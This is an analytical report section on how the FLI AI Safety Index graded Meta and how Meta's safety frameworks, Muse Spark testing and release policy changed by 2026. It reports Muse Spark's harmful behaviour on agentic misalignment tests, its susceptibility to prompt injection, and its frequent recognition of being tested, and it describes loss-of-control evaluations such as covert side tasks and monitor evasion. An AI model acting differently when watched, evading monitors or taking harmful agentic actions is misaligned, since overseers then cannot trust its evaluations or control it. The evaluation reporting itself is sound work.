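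**Reviewers decide how to weigh the evidence.** The Future of Life Institute (FLI) accepts that letting experts use their judgement makes it harder to keep grades consistent. Fixed weights would also depend on the judgement of whoever chose them. But FLI could publish each reviewer's grades anonymously, so readers could see whether a D+ for Meta reflected agreement or an average of a B- and an F.

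**The index grades disclosure more than safety.** This is the most serious objection for anyone using the grades to judge whether Meta has become safer. FLI says it cannot assess some critical practices, such as spending to protect model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose them. It also counts completing its survey as an indicator, so a company can improve its record just by responding. The current harms domain depends least on what companies say about themselves, since it relies heavily on benchmark tests and reported incidents. Meta tied for sixth of nine in that domain in July 2026, two places below its overall rank. Its rise therefore came from the domains where its own documents and answers count for more.

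Tegmark told *IEEE Spectrum* in December 2024 that the index was meant to give companies an incentive to improve, not to shame them. He has since pointed to the growing response to the survey as a sign of success, telling Axios, "It shows that they care." Meta's decision to take part fits that view, but it shows only that Meta cares about how it looks in the index, not that it builds safer models. Tegmark wants regulation as well as the index. He told Kulp that competition pushes even well-meaning companies to rush out products, and he wants an agency that would require companies to convince experts a model is safe before they sell it.

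### Other organisations' ratings

Other raters have also generally placed Meta behind the leading companies on safety, but their work is not fully independent of FLI's. SaferAI supplied the list of indicators that FLI uses for safety frameworks and shared its underlying evidence. FLI's reviewers did their own scoring in 2026, so if they and SaferAI agreed, different people would have reached similar conclusions from much the same evidence, which could still be incomplete. SaferAI also rates what a framework promises, so a good score is not evidence that Meta keeps those promises.

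AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's website, has rated Meta well below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on preventing extreme risks. Its work also overlaps with the index. The Future of Life Institute credits the site as an inspiration and uses its list of companies' safety research in the index's existential safety domain, adding newer papers and companies that the site does not cover. If Stein-Perlman missed relevant work by Meta, both ratings could be too low.

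Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is a more independent comparison, because it measures disclosure and FLI stopped using it after the first edition of the Safety Index. In May 2024, Meta scored higher on Stanford's index than its main US rivals, earning points for sharing details about how it built and distributed Llama. Meta's score fell sharply in the December 2025 edition, which fits FLI's finding that Meta had disclosed less about Llama 4 than about Llama 3.1.

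## What Meta changed between the editions

In late 2024, Meta let anyone download its most capable model and had not published a safety framework. By mid-2026, it kept its flagship model's weights private, had published a framework and revised it once, and had released a safety report of more than 150 pages on that model. Meta has substantively changed how it tests and releases models, but it has not yet put some of its new commitments into practice, and its grade for current harms fell.

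### How the first framework worked

Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, the deadline it had agreed to in Seoul. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and applied only to models that matched or exceeded the best available.

The process had four steps:

1. Meta chose catastrophic outcomes to prevent, such as a model breaking into a well-protected company network without human help. Each outcome had to be plausible, devastating, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or irreversible in its effects.
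2. It wrote "threat scenarios" describing how someone might bring about each outcome, and listed the capabilities a model would need.
3. It tested models for those capabilities during training. If a model did well, Meta ran more demanding tests, which could include uplift trials.
4. It assigned the model a risk level and added safeguards, and a leadership team then decided whether to release it.

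Meta could release a model with moderate risk. A high-risk model would give significant help towards a threat scenario, and Meta would not release it unless safeguards reduced the risk to moderate. A critical-risk model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta promised to stop developing it and restrict access to a few experts until it found adequate safeguards.

Meta's promise to stop applied only to a model that "uniquely" enabled a scenario, which Meta defined to mean that the scenario would not happen without that particular model. If a rival's model could do the same job, Meta could argue that its own was not critical. Meta could also look for other obstacles to the catastrophe, add them to the framework as new scenarios and move the model down to high risk. The framework set no numerical limits because Meta considered the science of evaluation too immature.

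### What the 2026 revision changed

Meta published the second version on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched its new flagship model, Muse Spark. In the change log of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta is fairly open about what it loosened.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Main test | Would the model "uniquely enable" a scenario? | Could it "substantially contribute" to one? |
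| Response to high risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Response to critical risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with mitigations" |
| Who decides on release | A leadership team | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |
| Reporting | Plans to keep publishing model cards and papers | A preparedness report for each major release |

The new test is stricter because a model only has to be a material factor in a scenario, even if others could play the same part. The responses are softer, but the difference is small for high-risk models, since Meta also had to reduce their risk to moderate under the first version. The change matters more for critical-risk models, because Meta may now continue development if it has validated safeguards that bring the risk to moderate or lower. This is still a conditional pause, but stopping is no longer the default.

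The Future of Life Institute's report that Meta had "backslided" on its pause commitment is fair, but Sabina Nong's statement that Meta had abandoned the commitment entirely is an overstatement. One reviewer also complained that all the developers excuse themselves from strict rules when competitors don't follow similar ones, though Meta's framework has no explicit clause allowing this.

The reviewers raised Meta's grade for safety frameworks from D+ to C- and praised its "strong threat modeling". They made three main criticisms, and the document only partly supports two of them.

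Meta publishes some numbers, but no score at which a model's biological or chemical knowledge makes it high risk. In cybersecurity, a model counts as moderate risk or lower if it solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, given ten attempts at each. On BioTIER, a test of requests that could help someone develop biological weapons, Meta's example of an acceptable result is safe responses to at least 80% of ordinary requests and 40% of those using typical attacks on the safeguards. One reviewer considered the framework inadequate on biological and chemical weapons, and the missing score supports that view.

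Some of the published limits are also lenient. For models with certain capabilities, Meta gives harmful behaviour in at most 50% of cases as an example of an acceptable result on a test called Agentic Misalignment. Muse Spark scored 47.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 0%. Meta published the limit a day before launching Muse Spark, so it probably already knew roughly how the model would score.

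The framework's scope is still narrow, but broader than in the first version. It leaves out harms that develop gradually, defers nuclear, radiological and physical risks to future research, and does not treat manipulation as a separate risk. Meta originally counted an outcome only if existing tools could not already produce it. It now excludes general-purpose AI from those tools, so Meta can no longer discount a risk from its own model because a rival's model already poses it. This partly answers the objection that the baseline for marginal risk rises with every release, although Meta still allows existing AI models in the comparison groups for uplift trials.

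The criticism that Meta's board has no power over releases is correct. The board oversees compliance, but either the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk, who reports to that officer, can approve a model.

The new section on loss of control focuses on Meta's ability to test a model before deployment and monitor it in use. Meta first checks whether the model shows basic warning signs, such as completing software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or secretly doing a second task alongside the assigned one. If it does, Meta gives it harder tests, such as doing a senior research engineer's work or evading a monitor. The reviewers welcomed this as a constructive attempt but judged the industry's efforts, including Meta's, "entirely inadequate".

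### Testing Muse Spark

Meta's disclosure on dangerous capabilities for Llama 4 was about a page long and contained no numerical results. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives scores on dozens of tests, usually alongside those of rival models. Meta announced the report on 8 April 2026, the day it launched Muse Spark, but the published version is dated 28 April.

Meta concluded that Muse Spark posed a high chemical and biological risk before safeguards. The model scored well above human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and Meta could not rule out that it would help someone acquire or release a harmful agent. The company added refusals, systems to detect persistent misuse and long-term monitoring of suspicious users, then lowered its rating to "moderate or lower". It rated the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control "moderate or lower"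 even before safeguards.

In Meta's tests, Muse Spark refused 98.0% of BioTIER requests, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison probably favors Meta, because it tested its own complete product, including the filters around the model, but tested the rival models through programming interfaces that may lack the protections in their consumer apps.

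Meta also published results in which its model, Muse Spark, did worse than competitors' models. On AgentHarm, which asks models to carry out harmful tasks in several steps, Muse Spark complied 26.0% of the time, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5.4 and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark was also more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

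Apollo Research, one of the outside testers Meta named in its survey answers, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its safety results are unreliable. In a follow-up, Meta found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in three of 20 evaluations. None of the three involved dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch decision.

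The testing addressed several of the reviewers' earlier complaints. Meta tested a "helpful-only" version without safety training for chemical and biological risks and gave outside testers access to such a version. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also noted that outside tests finished before Meta began broad internal use of the model, whereas OpenAI's finished after its own broad internal use had begun. But Meta ran no uplift trial, and FLI found no tests for manipulation. Meta also postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help experts develop new biological weapons, leaving it until a future deployment required one.

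Meta has kept publishing these reports. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covered a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer and uses several agents. Meta placed this version in the same risk categories as the original. In a report on Muse Spark 1.1 dated 9 July 2026, Meta (2026) again found high risk before safeguards and "moderate or lower" risk after them. That report came out after FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so it did not affect the July grades.

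### The end of open flagships

In its first framework, Meta planned to keep releasing models openly, and it released Llama 4 Maverick's weights two months later. FLI found no tamper-resistant safeguards on them. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a letter on "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta later kept Muse Spark's weights private.

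Meta has not ruled out releasing weights again. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company said its safety standards would apply to both open and closed models. Meta did not explain in the post why Muse Spark was closed.

However, Meta could hardly have released this model openly under its own framework. Muse Spark's acceptable rating depends on refusals and monitoring, which Meta could not enforce once the weights were public. Before an open release, the framework requires Meta to consider attackers who retrain the model, and to estimate the worst it could do by training it on dangerous tasks. Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning of Muse Spark because users would not have the weights.

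Closing the weights therefore removed the reviewers' main objection to Llama, at least for new models. It also made independent testing harder, which is consistent with Zuckerberg's 2024 argument for openness. Meta initially offered Muse Spark only through its own products, with no programming interface for outsiders. None of the four outside benchmark suites in FLI's July 2026 grading sheet had a result for Muse Spark.

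### Smaller changes and unkept promises

FLI's summary credits Meta with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but FLI's grading sheet contradicts this. According to the sheet, the Meta AI programme pays $500 to $30,000 for privacy and security flaws only, and Meta had not updated it since releasing Muse Spark. This suggests that little had changed since 2024.

The reviewers noticed a change of tone after Alexandr Wang took over Meta's AI work and Yann LeCun left. They said Meta had begun to engage with the risks of advanced AI. Its information-sharing grade rose from D- to D+, though the reviewers still described a "weak disclosure record" and an adversarial stance towards safety regulation. In its 2026 framework, Meta promised to publish a specification of how its models should behave, but FLI had found no such document by June.

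Meta's opposition to regulation has changed less than its tone. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Two months later, Meta set up a political action committee to support state candidates who favoured the AI industry. It was lobbying against stricter rules while its safety staff were expanding their tests.

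### Child safety and other continuing problems

Meta's grade for current harms fell from D+ to D- in July 2026. One reviewer called the company "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury verdict and incidents involving sexual companion chatbots.

The verdict came in a New Mexico case about Facebook and Instagram, so it is weak evidence about the safety of the Muse models. Meta's chatbots are more relevant. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed them to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

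The index's new indicators for major incidents and military use may also have lowered Meta's grade. Meta had reversed its earlier ban on military applications. The reviewers had no outside benchmark results for Muse Spark, so they had less evidence to offset these problems. Meta itself reported good results on some of the same tests, including the lowest rate of harmful actions among the models it compared on TextQuests, a set of text-based games.

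Meta could have provided better evidence on child safety. It said it had tested Muse Spark against its content policies, which cover child safety, but it published no numerical results from those tests. It disclosed far more about the risk of biological attacks than about the harms its products had already been accused of causing.

Meta's governance grade rose from D to D+, though the reviewers said its whistleblowing record was inconsistent with its policy. They again criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases. Meta's existential safety grade remained an F, because testing for loss of control falls far short of a plan for controlling superintelligence.

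### What explains the changes

The evidence does not point to a single cause, and Meta has not said how much weight it gave to each pressure. These are the likeliest explanations:

| Change | Practice or document? | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First safety framework | Document | Seoul commitments |
| Revised framework | Document that Meta now applies | US and EU law |
| Broader testing and longer reports | Practice | New management and rivals' example |
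| Private weights for flagship models | Practice | Competition, possibly safety |
| Completing FLI's survey | Disclosure | The index |
| More serious tone on extreme risks | Public statements | New management |

The index's clearest effect is on Meta's decision to answer the survey. Max Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but Axios did not report which companies he meant. Meta published its first framework two months after receiving an F, but it had already promised one in Seoul. The index is also unlikely to have led Meta to close its weights, because Zuckerberg signalled that change in July 2025 and FLI first urged Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights that December. Meta followed FLI's advice to publish more test results, but it still keeps its full whistleblowing policy private.

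California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. The Future of Life Institute noted that five companies, including Meta, had published or updated their frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached.

The wording of Meta's revised framework supports this explanation. One of its definitions of a frontier model uses the same computing threshold as SB 53, 10^26 operations. Meta's promises to give authorities summaries of risks from internal use and to let staff report catastrophic dangers anonymously also resemble the law's requirements. Its rules for reviewing the framework closely follow the EU code. Meta had refused to sign that code, but this did not exempt it from the AI Act itself.

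SB 53 is a weaker explanation for the length and candour of the Muse Spark report, because it requires only summaries and may not have applied to this model. Meta classified Muse Spark as a frontier model because it was likely to be more capable than its earlier models, and did not say that the model had passed the law's computing threshold.

Wang's arrival probably explains more of the testing. His former company, Scale AI, had developed safety tests as well as training data. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*, Meta tested Muse Spark before release with PropensityBench, which researchers at the university had developed with Scale AI. Meta's framework also sets an example limit on MASK, which Scale AI helped create to test honesty under pressure. Meta may also have been influenced by Anthropic and OpenAI, which were already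 publishing long safety reports when it began.

Meta had a commercial reason to stop giving away its best model, since publishing the weights would have given rivals a strong model to build on. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its AI systems and claimed that Muse Spark could match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the computing power. Meta's high-risk rating also provides a safety reason to withhold the weights, so the closed release alone does not show which motive mattered more.
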